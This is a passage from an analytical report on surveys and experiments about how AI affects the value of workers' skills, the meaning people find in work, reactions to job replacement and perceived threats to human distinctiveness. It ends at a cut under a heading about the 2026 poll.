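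The paper also cites earlier research in which creators felt torn between staying relevant in the market and keeping their artistic integrity. An illustrator who refuses to use AI may find that clients think she is slow and expensive. If she uses it, she may keep her clients but feel that the pictures are no longer hers. She could say in either case that AI had devalued her work, though its market value falls only in the first.

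AI can give one group of collaborators some of another group's skills. For *Generative AI as a Mediator in Creator Collaboration*, Kim, Kim and Choi (2026) studied ten story writers and ten visual designers in the South Korean games industry through interviews and design workshops. The participants hoped that AI would bridge knowledge gaps between the two professions and make working with people from a different background less stressful. They also worried that it would reduce communication and put their reputations at risk.

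A writer who can use AI to turn a paragraph into a rough picture no longer needs a designer for the first sketch. The designer may welcome this because the writer's wishes are clearer, or may see that a paid stage of the job has gone. The same exchange took place between the Danish architects and engineers. Interviews can show that such exchanges happen, but measuring their effect on fees would require several years of invoices from the same illustrators and translators.

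### What pollsters ask instead

Representative polls rarely ask people directly whether AI has made their own skills worth less. The closest wording comes from a Resume Now survey, in which 16% of workers said AI was already taking over parts of their job or lowering its value. Because that answer combines two different effects, the 16% doesn't measure devaluation alone. The company's headline figure of 41% is even less precise, because it adds the 25% who said AI was starting to overlap with their responsibilities. Resume Now also sells a résumé-writing tool, so it benefits when workers feel insecure.

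Other polls combine pay with job loss. JFF (2026), an American employment and training non-profit, found that 45% of respondents cited "job displacement and/or changes to wages and work" as a harm of AI. Someone who expected to keep their job at lower pay and someone who expected to lose it would both choose that answer. The Elon University question about whether jobs will pay enough for a decent lifestyle was only about pay, but it covered most jobs rather than the respondent's own skill.

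To measure this directly, a pollster could ask workers to name the skill that matters most in their job, and whether employers or clients now pay more, less or the same for it compared with three years ago. The pollster could also ask whether people respect the skill more or less. Questions about the cause would come last, so that mentioning AI did not suggest the answer.

Pew Research Center's *Americans more likely to say chatbots help rather than hurt their productivity* (2026) reports that adults more often say chatbots help their creativity than hurt it. Adults under 30 are as likely to say one as the other, according to Pew's *Unlike older Americans, adults under 30 are just as likely to think* (2026). Pew's question is about people's ability to be creative, so it is closer to deskilling than to the feeling that one's skills have lost value. A young illustrator could say that chatbots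 help her to have ideas and also find that nobody will pay for those ideas.

A survey by ACC, a group of communications and marketing firms, has the same problem and also a conflict of interest. Its main result, announced in a press release from Acceleration Agency, was that workers fear dependence on AI more than being replaced by it. A translator whose rate has halved could truthfully say that she fears neither. ACC owns the public relations firm DKC, and its clients include Meta and Google, which both sell AI products. The result suits those clients, because dependence sounds like a problem that workers can solve with better habits, while replacement is something a company does to them. The result may still be true, since dependence was also the most common concern in Henley Business School's survey.

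## Work as a source of purpose and self-respect

Besides pay, a job can give people purpose, status, company and a structure for the day. A translator may be glad that patients can read her leaflets, and enjoy her reputation as the person who knows Hungarian. She may have lunch with the same colleagues every day, and get up at seven because work starts at nine. If she lost her job but kept her income, she could lose all of these. She might also lose some self-respect if she takes pride in earning her own living.

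The psychologist Marie Jahoda, who with colleagues studied the Austrian village of Marienthal after its factory closed in the early 1930s, argued that unemployment hurts people partly by taking away their sense of purpose and self-respect. Few people look for a job to have a reason to get up, so they may notice that benefit only after they lose the job. Pollsters mostly ask people who still have jobs, so their surveys may miss some of what work provides.

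### How much work means to people

A survey published in October 2026 by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center found that 81% of American workers considered paid work extremely or very important to their role in their family. Seventy percent said the same about their sense of meaning and purpose, and 64% about their personal identity.

Other pollsters have found much lower figures. SOFX, a news site, reports a Pew survey in which 39% of US workers called their job or career extremely or very important to their overall identity. FOX 7 Austin's *Fewer than 1 in 5 Americans feel their job has purpose* describes a Gallup study in which 18% felt their job had a purpose they believed in, while 45% said they worked mainly for pay and benefits.

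Work can matter a lot to someone's sense of purpose even if the job seems pointless. A man who packs boxes to put his daughter through university might tell Elon's researchers that paid work is very important to his sense of purpose, but tell Gallup that he doesn't believe in the purpose of his job. The 81% for family roles suggests that many workers see work as he does.

The gap between Elon's 64% and Pew's 39% is harder to explain, because both questions were about identity. Elon's phrase "paid work" may bring to mind being a breadwinner, while Pew's "job or career" suggests a particular occupation, so Pew's question is probably closer to professional identity. People answering a survey about AI and work may also be thinking more than usual about what they would miss without work.

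The reasons workers gave for using AI suggest that they care about more than money. Among those who use language models on the job, 46% told the Elon centre that doing their job better was an extremely or very important reason, and 22% said the same about getting a raise or promotion. But doing a job better is also a way to keep it, and some respondents may have been reluctant to say they wanted a raise.

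### Whether people expect AI to take this away

In the Elon survey, 65% of all adults agreed with a statement that people would lose purpose and dignity if AI made their work less meaningful. The statement is conditional, so it doesn't measure what people expect AI to do. Someone who thinks AI will make most jobs more interesting can still agree with it. By contrast, the 62% who expected most available jobs to be dull and unfulfilling were making a forecast.

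The 65% may also be too high because of agreement bias, the tendency to agree with whatever statement a survey presents, which may also have affected Verasight's question about job losses. A pollster can check for this by showing half the sample the opposite statement, that people will keep their purpose and dignity even if work becomes less meaningful. Suppose 50% agreed with that and the other 50% disagreed. The share expecting people to lose purpose and dignity would then be 65% with the original wording and 50% with the opposite wording. The average is 57.5%, so the bias would have added 7.5 points to the original figure.

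A forced choice avoids agreement bias because respondents can't agree with both statements. In an earlier poll by the same centre, Rainie and Anderson found that 64% chose the statement that AI will undermine our sense of purpose over the statement that it will let us find more purpose. Agreement bias is therefore unlikely to account for most of the 65%.

Offering a middle answer seems to make more difference. The Elon centre also asked whether, in five years' time, AI would make it easier or harder for workers to flourish and live meaningful lives, and let people answer that it would do both equally. Only 34% of adults chose "harder", and 26% chose "easier". People who expect both effects cannot say so when asked to agree or disagree.

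People who use AI are a little less pessimistic. Among those who had used a language model in the past week, 61% agreed with the statement about purpose and dignity. If these people make up 65% of adults, as Rainie and Anderson estimated in May, the figure for everyone else would be about 72%. Among the same users, 30% expected flourishing to become easier and 30% expected it to become harder.

### What it would take to make people stop working

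In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) asked workers how much money it would take for them to leave their jobs. The polling organisation More in Common surveyed a representative sample of 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India. Julian Jacobs is affiliated with the University of Oxford and with Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which supported the research.

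Jacobs sorted workers into four "Work Values" profiles according to what mainly motivates them.

| Profile | What these workers mainly value | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | Purpose, learning or a feeling of contributing to society | About 33% |
| Transactional | Pay and benefits | 26% |
| Community | Belonging and the chance to socialise | 23% |
| Status-driven | Recognition and prestige | 17% |

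Each of the four profiles makes up about the same share of workers across income levels and types of job, so a warehouse worker is roughly as likely as a lawyer to value work mainly for its own sake. Overall, 81% of workers were satisfied with their jobs.

Jacobs's conclusion that most workers are attached to their jobs for non-monetary reasons may depend on the choice of profiles, because three of the four are non-monetary. If workers fell into the four at random, 75% would land in those three, almost exactly the share Jacobs found. The result might have looked quite different with separate profiles for salary, job security and benefits. The classification also gives each worker only one main motive, so a nurse classified as "intrinsic" may still care a lot about her pay.

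The income question avoids this difficulty. Workers considered leaving their job for a guaranteed income, set as a percentage of their current salary. The amounts rose in steps of ten percentage points to 120%. The lowest amount a worker would accept shows how attached they are to the job itself.

Suppose a translator earns $50,000 a year and would quit for a guaranteed income of $40,000. For her, the job's burdens, such as tiredness and commuting, outweigh its non-monetary benefits by at least $10,000 a year. A colleague on the same salary who would refuse even $60,000 to quit values the job at more than $10,000 a year on top of his pay.

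Most people would leave their jobs if they were paid their full salary to do so. At least half of intrinsic workers, who work mainly for purpose, learning or contribution, would leave for 80% of their salary. The median for transactional workers was 70%. But 20% of all workers would stay even if offered 120% of their salary to leave. That share was 21% among low earners, 18% among middle earners and 22% among high earners.

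Jacobs found that intrinsic workers asked for only about two percentage points more of their salary than transactional ones, after controlling for income, occupation, country and demographic characteristics. Nearly one in four intrinsic workers refused every offer, and the premium rises to five or six points when the calculation allows for them. On a salary of $50,000, the premium is between $1,000 and $3,000 a year. About a fifth of all workers refused every offer and about a third are intrinsic, so the refusal rate among the others must be about 18%. SmarterArticles uses this survey to argue that money would comfort the most attached workers least. It is right about the direction, but the difference between workers with different motives is much smaller than the difference between those who would refuse every offer and everyone else.

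Answers to a hypothetical offer may not match the decisions people would make if it were real. Some who refused may have doubted that anyone would pay them for life, or may have expected a promotion. Some who accepted may have been planning to find more enjoyable work. Respondents were also imagining a choice to leave while their friends and former colleagues kept working. Workers whose occupation disappears don't have that choice, and may not have a guaranteed income.

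Google sells AI systems that may replace workers, so it has an interest in how people see the loss of work. The finding that most people would happily leave their jobs on full pay might serve that interest. Jacobs's main conclusion, that a basic income could fail to make up for what workers lose, serves it much less. The paper also includes a disclaimer that its views are not necessarily DeepMind's.

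### Does losing work mean losing meaning?

*Work and meaning in the age of AI* (2023), a paper from the Brookings Institution, examines the worry that technological change might take away people's sense of meaning as well as their jobs. The simplest version of the argument is that people will lose meaning because AI will remove the work that gives it to them, which follows only if they can't find the same meaning elsewhere.

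Many people get meaning from work, though how many depends on the question asked. People don't seem to need paid work for a meaningful life, however. Asterisk's *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* gives the example of 18th-century aristocrats, who didn't work for pay or see work as a source of meaning, and who spent much of their time on relationships at court. But aristocrats were rich and had a recognised rank. A translator without a job would have neither, so the example shows that life without work can be meaningful for people who already have status.

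Few people have lost their jobs to AI so far. In Dixon's survey, about 3% of employed Americans said they had lost a job because of it since 2023. But AI might also take meaning out of jobs that continue, as in Gans's model, and employment statistics would not show that loss. The Straits Times' *Why AI’s gains could come with a burnout cost* (2026) quotes an executive who sometimes wonders "why I bother going to work at all", because machines are doing more of the tasks that used to define his job.

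Research on unemployment and retirement gives some idea of whether people could find meaning outside work. Studies that follow the same people over several years generally find that losing a job lowers their satisfaction with life by more than the lost income explains. In the village of Marienthal, Jahoda and her colleagues found that unemployed people borrowed fewer library books even though they had much more time to read. But the villagers were also very poor, so their experience is a bad guide to life on a comfortable basic income.

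Many retired people are content without work, though they also have pensions. The economists Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found in German survey data that long-term unemployed people became more satisfied with their lives when they retired. They had no job before or after retiring, so a sense of purpose from work can't explain the improvement. The main change was that nobody expected them to have a job any more. Much of the harm of unemployment may therefore come from people losing self-respect because they aren't doing what others expect.

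If so, AI's effect on self-respect may depend on how many people it puts out of work. The economist Andrew Clark found in British data that unemployment hurt men less in regions where more people were unemployed. If AI replaces one worker in 20, that worker will probably feel like the unemployed people in those studies. If it replaces most workers, people may stop expecting one another to have jobs, and being out of work might feel more like retirement. But a 22-year-old who has never found a job wouldn't have a career to look back on, as a retired person does.

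Losing an occupation may be worse than losing a job. 张 (2026), in *AI与人*, an article for the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, reports an example from the psychologist Tahira Probst of Washington State University Vancouver. A bartender whose bar closes can tend another bar, but a medical transcriptionist replaced by software may find no similar job anywhere. Past research on unemployment mostly covers people like the bartender, so it may understate how much AI would affect people's sense of who they are.

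Jacobs's survey offers some hope that people would replace what they lost. Workers who valued their jobs for non-monetary reasons were more likely to say they would volunteer or do something similar to work if they received a guaranteed income but could no longer do their current job. Volunteering can provide company and structure, and often purpose. Jacobin's *Work, Well-Being, and the Prospect of Job Extinction* (2025) describes another benefit of work, workers' power to resist changes they dislike. Volunteering would provide less of this power. For example, a strike by hospital volunteers would put less pressure on a government than a strike by nurses.

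### Losing a job to a robot or to a person

A worker's self-respect may also depend on who or what takes the job. Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2019), in *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement*, found that people generally prefer to see a worker's job go to another human rather than a robot. But when they imagined losing their own job, they preferred to lose it to a robot.

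Granulo and colleagues attribute the reversal to self-threat, the feeling that an event damages one's view of oneself. If a company replaces a translator with another translator, she is likely to wonder what the new one has that she lacks. She is much less likely to compare herself with a machine in this way. Boston University's *Do people prefer being replaced by a robot* adds that people feel more self-threat when they imagine losing their own job than when they imagine someone else losing theirs, so they judge the two cases differently.

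However, the participants expected a robot to do more damage to their economic future than a human replacement would. This makes sense, because a robot that can do the job at one company can do it at others. Big Think reports that the researchers also surveyed 296 manufacturing workers, a third of whom expected technology to replace them soon. These workers, too, would rather be replaced by robots than by other people.

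According to the Technical University of Munich (2019), Fuchs concluded that people who lose a job to a robot need new skills more than help with their self-esteem. Reynolds, writing for the British Psychological Society, gives similar advice. But the experiments showed only that being replaced by a robot threatened people's self-image less than being replaced by another person, not that the threat was small. Participants in the main experiments were also imagining a job loss, so they had not experienced months without work.

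Fuchs also suggested that workers' representatives might protest less about job losses from automation than from outsourcing. If so, job losses to AI could humiliate a company's staff less and, for the same reason, provoke less organised resistance.

These findings fit awkwardly with Gans's model, in which a program reduces a worker's sense of contribution as much as a colleague who does the job equally well. Granulo and colleagues' participants reacted differently to the two.

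The experiments are from 2019, before chatbots could write essays or fix software. People who lose their jobs to a robot may feel little shame because they never thought they could lift as much or work all night. A translator may find it harder to accept being replaced by a program that writes better than she does. If so, losing a job to AI could threaten both her self-image and her economic future. Repeating the experiments with writers and chatbots would be a good way to test this. The original comparison also leaves out the common case of a worker who loses her job to a person who uses AI. She might compare herself with that person and also fear that the tool will spread.

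### Worry, withdrawal and overwork

People who keep their jobs may still lose some of what work gives them because they fear AI. Yamada (2026) found in Japanese data that anxiety about AI reduced workers' engagement and their sense that their work was meaningful, and made them more likely to want to leave their jobs. The intention to leave was stronger among younger and older workers, while middle-aged workers tended to stay. Mental health worsened mainly among younger and self-employed people.

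Comparing workers would not show whether anxiety made work feel less meaningful or the reverse, since people who already find their jobs pointless may worry more. Yamada therefore used two indexes of how exposed each occupation is to AI and automation as instrumental variables. A worker's bad mood can't change their occupation's score, so differences in anxiety that follow the scores are unlikely to come from mood. The method works only if exposure affects meaning solely through anxiety, which is doubtful because exposed occupations involve different tasks, and some may always have been less meaningful.

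*Perception of AI-induced occupational replacement risk and withdrawal behavior* explains how fear of being replaced by AI could make work feel less meaningful. It proposes that work feels meaningful partly because it expresses who someone is, so work loses significance when people start to doubt that their occupation is important or unique.

Workers who fear that their whole occupation will disappear may put in less effort or behave worse. Probst and colleagues surveyed people in 18 industries and found that those with this worry more often made excuses for conduct they would normally consider wrong. They also reported being late and browsing unrelated websites at work more often. According to 张, the effect was much stronger in finance and insurance, which are highly exposed to AI, than in forestry and construction. The researchers think some workers see this behaviour as compensation for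 unfair treatment. But people reported their own misconduct, so those who admit to worrying may simply be more willing to admit to being late.

Other workers seem to respond by working more. Kommersant's *Трудоголизм связали с угрозой автоматизации* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a study of 337 information and communication technology employees in China. According to SmarterArticles, the study appeared in Frontiers in Public Health on 24 November 2026. The employees rated how much they worried about new technology replacing staff, how meaningful they found their work and how much they tended to overwork. A month later, they answered questions about burnout.

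People who were more afraid of losing their jobs were more likely to be workaholics, especially if they found their work meaningful. The researchers call this "defensive workaholism", meaning that people overwork to protect their jobs. This is plausible, because people who love their jobs have more to lose, and working late is one of the few things they can do to keep them. The workaholics also had more signs of burnout a month later.

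But the two surveys don't show that fear leads to burnout. The researchers measured fear and overwork at the same time, so overwork may make people anxious, or struggling companies may both frighten their staff and demand long hours. They measured burnout only once, so the workaholics may have been just as burnt out a month earlier. Measuring everything both times would have let the researchers test whether people who were more afraid at the start became more burnt out during the month. With 337 people, even a correlation as weak as about 0.11 counts as statistically significant.

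Similar doubts apply to much of the research on AI and burnout. *Artificial intelligence-driven work systems and employee burnout* (2026), a systematic review, found that studies seldom explained the link between AI and burnout by a single cause. Some pointed to job stress, others to job insecurity or work that interfered with family life. Most of the relevant studies were observational, so they can't show that any of these factors causes burnout.

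WorkAI, a Finnish research project, surveyed employees three times between autumn 2024 and autumn 2025, starting with 2,109 people. Frequent use of AI at work did not by itself appear to increase exhaustion, but people who tended to compare themselves with others were more exhausted.

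## Feeling that human uniqueness is under threat

Distinctiveness threat is the sense that AI erodes the line between humans and machines, and with it what makes humans special. Unlike fears about how AI will affect people's jobs, skills and purpose, it concerns what AI implies about people.

### Realistic and symbolic threats

Psychologists developed the idea by studying how groups of people react to one another. Integrated Threat Theory, which explains hostility towards outsiders, distinguishes realistic threats, to things like jobs, money and safety, from symbolic threats, to things like values and identity. A town might resent newcomers because they compete for flats, or because they celebrate different holidays. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) applies the distinction to AI, classing threats to jobs, energy and human survival as realistic, and threats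 to human uniqueness, values and autonomy as symbolic. Distinctiveness threat is therefore only one kind of symbolic threat. A parent may worry that chatbots teach children bad values without doubting that humans are special.

According to social identity theory, people define themselves partly by the groups they belong to, and they want those groups to be clearly different from others. In *Blurring human–machine distinctions*, Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten (2016) proposed that people treat humanity as such a group and robots as a rival one. In their view, a robot that resembles people too closely would cause unease even if it did no harm. They compare a lifelike robot to an impostor, such as someone who claims to be vegetarian but eats meat. Groups tend to react harshly to impostors because impostors blur the group's boundary.

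In their first experiment, 182 people each looked at photographs of either mechanical robots, humanoids with arms and legs but visible machinery, or androids, which closely copy the human body. They then rated statements such as "The robot seems to lessen the value of human existence" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average rating for damage to humans and their identity was 2.19 for mechanical robots, 2.62 for humanoids and 3.23 for androids. The middle of the scale is 4, so on average even the people who saw androids disagreed.

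For the second experiment, Ferrari and colleagues wrote a three-item scale of distinctiveness threat. One item was the statement that a type of robot gives the impression that "the differences between machines and humans have become increasingly flimsy". Among 51 psychology students, androids scored highest, and these scores accounted for the greater damage the students expected from them.

Müller, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *I, Robot*, replicated this with small groups of students in the Netherlands. In the first group, which had 55 students, androids averaged 5.76 on the distinctiveness scale, compared with 2.87 for humanoids and 1.89 for mechanical robots. But the students rated the damage androids would do at 4.12 on average, which is close to neutral. They agreed that androids blur the line between humans and machines, but not that this hurts anyone. A robotics engineer could agree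 that the differences have become flimsy and be pleased about it, so the scale probably measures blurring better than it measures threat.

In both papers, the effect depended much more on how human the robots looked than on how much mind people saw in them. It is therefore unclear how well these results apply to chatbots, which have no face.

Other experiments have measured both realistic threats (to jobs, resources and safety) and symbolic threats (to human identity). In *Can we control it?*, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017) showed Americans a video of robots, telling some viewers that the robots could disregard human commands and others that the robots could only obey. Viewers who were told the robots could disregard commands saw robots in general as a greater threat of both kinds and were more opposed to robotics research. Realistic threats often explained more of this opposition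 than symbolic threats did, so someone who opposes AI is not necessarily defending human specialness.

*Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025) reports an experiment in which some participants watched a video arguing that robots could have conscious minds and others watched one arguing that they could not. The first group rated the threat to human distinctiveness higher on average (5.06 versus 4.08), but the groups' ratings of the threat to jobs (6.09 versus 6.35) and to safety (4.21 versus 4.33) did not differ significantly. The first group was also more comfortable with robots, so the idea that robots could have minds can apparently make people both see humans as less distinctive and like robots better.

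### Three claims that people confuse

An article about AI and "what makes us human" may claim that AI has human traits, that humans are less special as a result, or that humans will lose abilities. Distinctiveness threat involves only the second claim.

Pocket calculators do arithmetic, which only people could once do, and many people who rely on them have become worse at mental arithmetic, but hardly anyone feels less human because of them. Similarly, someone who believes that humans have souls can accept that AI writes, jokes and consoles as well as people do and still think humans are just as special.

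Survey answers also suggest that thinking AI is smarter than you is separate from feeling threatened by it. Among the language-model users in Rainie and Anderson's poll, 56% thought AI models were smarter than they were, up from 49% in early 2025. But only 9% said they always or very often felt threatened when they thought about AI, and 7% said they felt obsolete.

Researchers sometimes combine these claims too. *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a psychiatric review, has a category called identity and human-machine boundary anxiety, which covers threats to human uniqueness, worries about artificial consciousness, and confusion about whether a chatbot is a tool or an independent agent. Someone who can't decide whether a chatbot has feelings belongs in that category, even if they have never wondered whether humans are special.

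*LLMorphism* (Capraro, 2026) describes one way people might get from the claim that AI has human traits to the claim that humans are less special. People notice that language models speak like humans and conclude that humans must think like language models. Capraro considers this a bias and argues that it may become more common as people talk to chatbots more. The inference is weak, since a calculator and a child can give the same answer to a sum by different methods. But the paper relies on argument rather than experiment, so it doesn't show how many people think this way.

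### Santoro and Monin's AI effect

In five studies with a total of 5,111 participants, Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin tested whether people change their idea of what is human when they hear about AI. According to Simmons's *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (2023), an article for Stanford's business school, the two psychologists became interested in the question when the program AlphaGo was beating the best Go players. People who discussed the news often sounded defensive and turned to what AI still couldn't do.

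Santoro and Monin began with a list of 20 human attributes. They expected people to see ten as shared with AI, such as using language, using logic, remembering things and recognising faces, and the other ten as distinctive to humans, such as having a sense of humour, being moral, feeling love and having relationships. In the first study, 200 people rated how capable humans and AI were on each attribute. They rated humans higher on all 20, even doing computations, but the gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones.

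In the second study, about 800 people read an article. Half read about advances in AI, and half read about the remarkable qualities of trees. They then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes was to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes higher, a result Santoro and Monin call the AI effect.

The other three studies tested different explanations. The third checked whether the effect arose because an article describing any non-human thing in human terms makes readers think harder about what is human. The fourth addressed demand, participants' tendency to guess what researchers want and oblige them. In the fifth, participants read no article and only learned that AI was improving, and the effect still appeared.

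Santoro and Monin had also predicted that reading about AI would lead people to rate the attributes humans share with it as less essential to being human, but participants who did so considered logic just as essential as the others did. Those who read about AI defended human uniqueness by putting more emphasis on the attributes that machines had not acquired.

It is unclear how much this increase matters outside the laboratory. Monin calls it a "bump", and Simmons gives no figure for its size. With about 400 people in each group, a difference as small as about 0.14 standard deviations would be statistically significant, so the effect could be very small. Monin also expects employers to value interpersonal skills more as a result. That doesn't necessarily follow, because people can consider love essential to being human without paying care workers more.

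The ratings don't show that anyone felt threatened, either. A person who has just read about bats may consider feathers more essential to being a bird, because feathers distinguish birds from bats. The AI article may have changed the ratings in the same way, by giving readers something to compare humans with, without making them anxious. To help settle this, researchers could measure distinctiveness threat in the same experiment and check whether the people who felt most threatened changed their ratings most.

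Participants also read about AI in the months before ChatGPT became popular. In an article for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, Santoro and Monin ask whether people who routinely use such tools still feel threatened by AI's advances. The list of attributes may be out of date too, since someone who has laughed at a chatbot's joke may now think of humour as shared. Anyone repeating the study today would first have to ask people again which attributes they think AI has. The effect should then appear only for attributes that people still think AI lacks.

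### Kim and McGill's dehumanisation effect

In *AI-induced dehumanization*, Kim and McGill (2024) ran five experiments with people from Prolific and found that machines that seemed to have emotions made real people seem less human. This suggests that people don't always react to AI by valuing human qualities more.

They attribute this to assimilation, a common effect in which thinking about one example pulls a person's judgement of a whole category towards it. For example, people who have just thought about a politician involved in a scandal trust politicians in general less. In the same way, people may count a machine that seems to have feelings as a sort of person. Because they still think it has much less of a mind than a human does, including it lowers their idea of what people are like.

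In the first experiment, 195 people watched the robot Atlas either dancing or doing parkour. Those who saw it dance attributed more mind to it. They were also more willing to support three harsh workplace practices: replacing factory meals with shakes, housing staff in tiny capsule rooms and tracking warehouse workers' movements with wristbands. Their average support was 3.04 out of 7, compared with 2.64 among those who saw the parkour.

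The second experiment, with 451 people, shows when the effect reverses. Participants watched the same videos, and some also read that the robot could see infrared, ultraviolet, X-ray and thermal images. They then rated people in general on eight statements, such as that a person would be "mechanical and cold, like a robot". Scores in the table range from 1 to 7, and higher scores mean participants saw people as less human.

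| What participants read about the robot | Robot dancing | Robot doing parkour |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities comparable to a person's | 3.32 | 2.99 |
| Also has superhuman vision | 2.83 | 3.16 |

The robot's dancing made people seem less human when its abilities were comparable to a person's, but more human when it also had superhuman vision. Kim and McGill think the superhuman ability reminded participants that the robot was a different kind of thing, so they contrasted people with it. This result also counts against the idea that participants were just less impressed by people after seeing a superior machine, since the robot with superhuman vision had the opposite effect. Perceived threat did not explain the pattern either, because it remained after the researchers controlled for threat.

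Whether AI makes people seem less human also depends on the type of ability it has. In the third experiment, 651 people read about one of three fictitious medical programs: a virtual therapist that responded to subtle emotions, a program that made sophisticated diagnoses, or one that only summarised survey answers. The average dehumanisation score was 3.12 for the therapist, 2.92 for the diagnostic program and 2.86 for the survey program. Only the therapist's score differed significantly from the others, so the ability to make sophisticated diagnoses did not significantly raise dehumanisation.

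The last two experiments included real choices. In one, 280 people read an article saying either that AI was becoming astonishingly good with emotions or that it still understood them badly. On a scale from 0 (an object with no intelligence) to 100 (a fully mature human), the first group rated an average person 78 and the second 83. Then everyone read about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses and chose whether to receive an Amazon or a Costco gift card if they won a draw. Sixty-five percent of the first group and 52% of the second chose Amazon. In the other experiment, 37% of people who had read about an emotionally sensitive virtual assistant gave a $0.25 bonus to a mental health fund for customer service staff, compared with 50% of people who had read about a more mechanical one.

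These choices may have other explanations. An article about astonishing AI might make people warm to technology companies such as Amazon. The mechanical assistant prepared a summary so that customers would not have to repeat themselves to a human operator, which may have reminded readers of the staff whom the fund would help. These objections apply less to the ratings of people in general, but the differences there were small, between 0.2 and 0.35 standard deviations. Participants also answered within minutes of the video or text, and Kim and McGill say only that the effect is at least temporary.

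### How ChatGPT affects people's view of their own minds

Kim and McGill measured how people saw others, so their results leave open how people would see themselves. People might also come to see themselves as less human, or they might defend their own humanity more strongly than other people's.

In *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024) asked participants to rate their own agency (the ability to act and plan) and experience (the ability to feel), and how unique each was to humans. Participants then saw answers written by a language model and rated everything again. Their ratings of their own agency and experience went up, while their ratings of how unique these were to humans went down.

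*Large Language Models Have Divergent Effects on Self-Perceptions of Mind* describes a study in which 133 online participants read examples of ChatGPT answering difficult questions, according to a summary by the developmental psychologist pilyoung. The psychologist suggests that people protect themselves by playing down ChatGPT when they compare it with their own minds, and show more concern when they compare it with humans in general.

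The result also has simpler possible explanations. People may rate themselves higher the second time because answering the questions once made them think about their own minds. Comparing the same people before and after they read ChatGPT's answers can't separate this from the effect of the answers, but adding a group that read something else in between could. And someone who rates agency as less unique to humans may just have learned something about AI that makes them think it has human traits, without being concerned or thinking that humans are less special.

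The finding about feelings is more surprising, because answering a difficult question shows knowledge and reasoning but not emotion. People may not separate thinking from feeling. In Kim and McGill's first experiment, participants also rated the dancing robot higher on both.

### Which reaction to expect

These results seem to conflict because the researchers measured different things. Santoro and Monin asked which attributes are essential to being human, while Kim and McGill asked to what extent people have such attributes. Someone could read about an empathetic chatbot, decide that warmth is essential to being human, and still consider the average stranger rather cold. Jacobs and colleagues asked people about their own minds, and people may well consider themselves warmer than the average stranger.

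People's reactions also depend on the kind of machine. News that AI is getting better at reasoning or games should lead people to emphasise feelings and relationships. A machine that seems emotional and otherwise comparable to a person should make other people seem less human, while one with obviously superhuman abilities should make them seem more human. *Artefacts of Change*, a philosophical paper on humanoid robots, similarly predicts that people may either keep searching for new traits that set them apart or adopt a more mechanistic view of themselves.

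Kim and McGill's results are hard to apply to current chatbots, which can sound sympathetic and also know far more than any person. The results predict that users who notice mainly the sympathy will see other people as less human, while those who notice mainly the knowledge will see them as more human. However, the superhuman ability in the experiment was X-ray and thermal vision, and a chatbot's wide knowledge may not seem as alien.

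Kim and McGill add that very lifelike androids, which they deliberately avoided, might threaten people's human identity enough to make them value other humans more. If so, slightly humanlike machines would lower people's view of one another, but extremely humanlike ones would raise it.

### Forecasts about human abilities

National pollsters mostly ask whether people will lose abilities because of AI, and seldom whether AI makes humans less special. In its July 2025 poll, the Imagining the Digital Future Center asked about 12 capacities. Respondents compared 2035 with the time before people used advanced AI, and could choose more positive change, more negative change, a fairly equal mix, little or no change, or "I don't know".

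About six months earlier, the center had asked 301 technology experts the same questions. Their answers were mostly negative for nine capacities and mostly positive for three. The table shows the public's answers and which way the experts leaned.

| Capacity | Public: more negative | Public: more positive | Experts leaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social and emotional intelligence | 55% | 9% | Negative |
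| Thinking deeply about complex concepts | 53% | 14% | Negative |
| Thinking analytically about thinking | 53% | 10% | Negative |
| Acting independently | 49% | 11% | Negative |
| Empathy and moral judgement | 49% | 8% | Negative |
| Decision-making and problem-solving | 48% | 16% | Positive |
| Innovative thinking and creativity | 45% | 17% | Positive |
| Confidence in native abilities | 43% | 17% | Negative |
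| Mental well-being | 42% | 12% | Negative |
| Self-identity, meaning and purpose | 42% | 9% | Negative |
| Trust in shared values and norms | 41% | 9% | Negative |
| Curiosity and capacity to learn | 38% | 24% | Positive |

The experts were less hopeful than the public about confidence in native abilities, with 48% of them expecting more negative change, compared with 43% of the public. On identity and purpose, 39% of the experts expected more negative change, about the same share as the public, and 18% expected more positive change, twice the public's share.

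Small differences like these mean little because the experts were not a random sample. Elon University's *Technology experts worry about the future of being human* calls the exercise a non-scientific canvassing. The center invited a select group, and nearly 200 participants also wrote full-length essays. People willing to write an essay about AI's effect on humanity probably have stronger views on it than most experts. The disagreement about decision-making, creativity and curiosity is easier to believe because the two groups leaned in opposite directions.

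The public was more negative about individual capacities than about the overall change. On average across the capacities, 47% expected more negative than positive change. But 25% thought that AI would change "the essence of being human" mostly for the worse, while 9% expected mostly improvement and 41% an equal mix. "Mostly for the worse" is stronger than "more negative than positive", which may explain part of the gap. Some respondents may also have thought of gains not on the list, such as longer lives.

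Pew asked a similar question a month before the center did. In Pew's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), based on 5,023 adults, about half expected the increased use of AI to worsen people's ability to form meaningful relationships. Fifty-three percent expected it to worsen people's ability to think creatively, 16% expected it to improve this ability, and 16% expected neither. The center's figures for creativity were 45% pessimistic and 17% optimistic. The pessimistic share was probably lower there because 23% chose equal positive and negative change, an option Pew did not offer in that form.

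People who use AI every day are not much more hopeful about relationships. Project Liberty Institute's *People Aren't Convinced AI Will Make Us Better Humans* (2025) reports a survey that the institute ran with the research firm SSRS. Among the 37% of adults who used AI every day, 53% expected it to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships and 12% expected it to make them better. More of these daily users expected AI to make people better at solving problems (46%) and making decisions (39%).

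The researchers also interviewed some of the survey respondents aged 18 to 29. Many said that AI had made them think about what humans add to job applications, counselling and art. This looks like the AI effect occurring outside a laboratory, although the survey they had just taken may have prompted these thoughts.

### Who answered the 2026 poll

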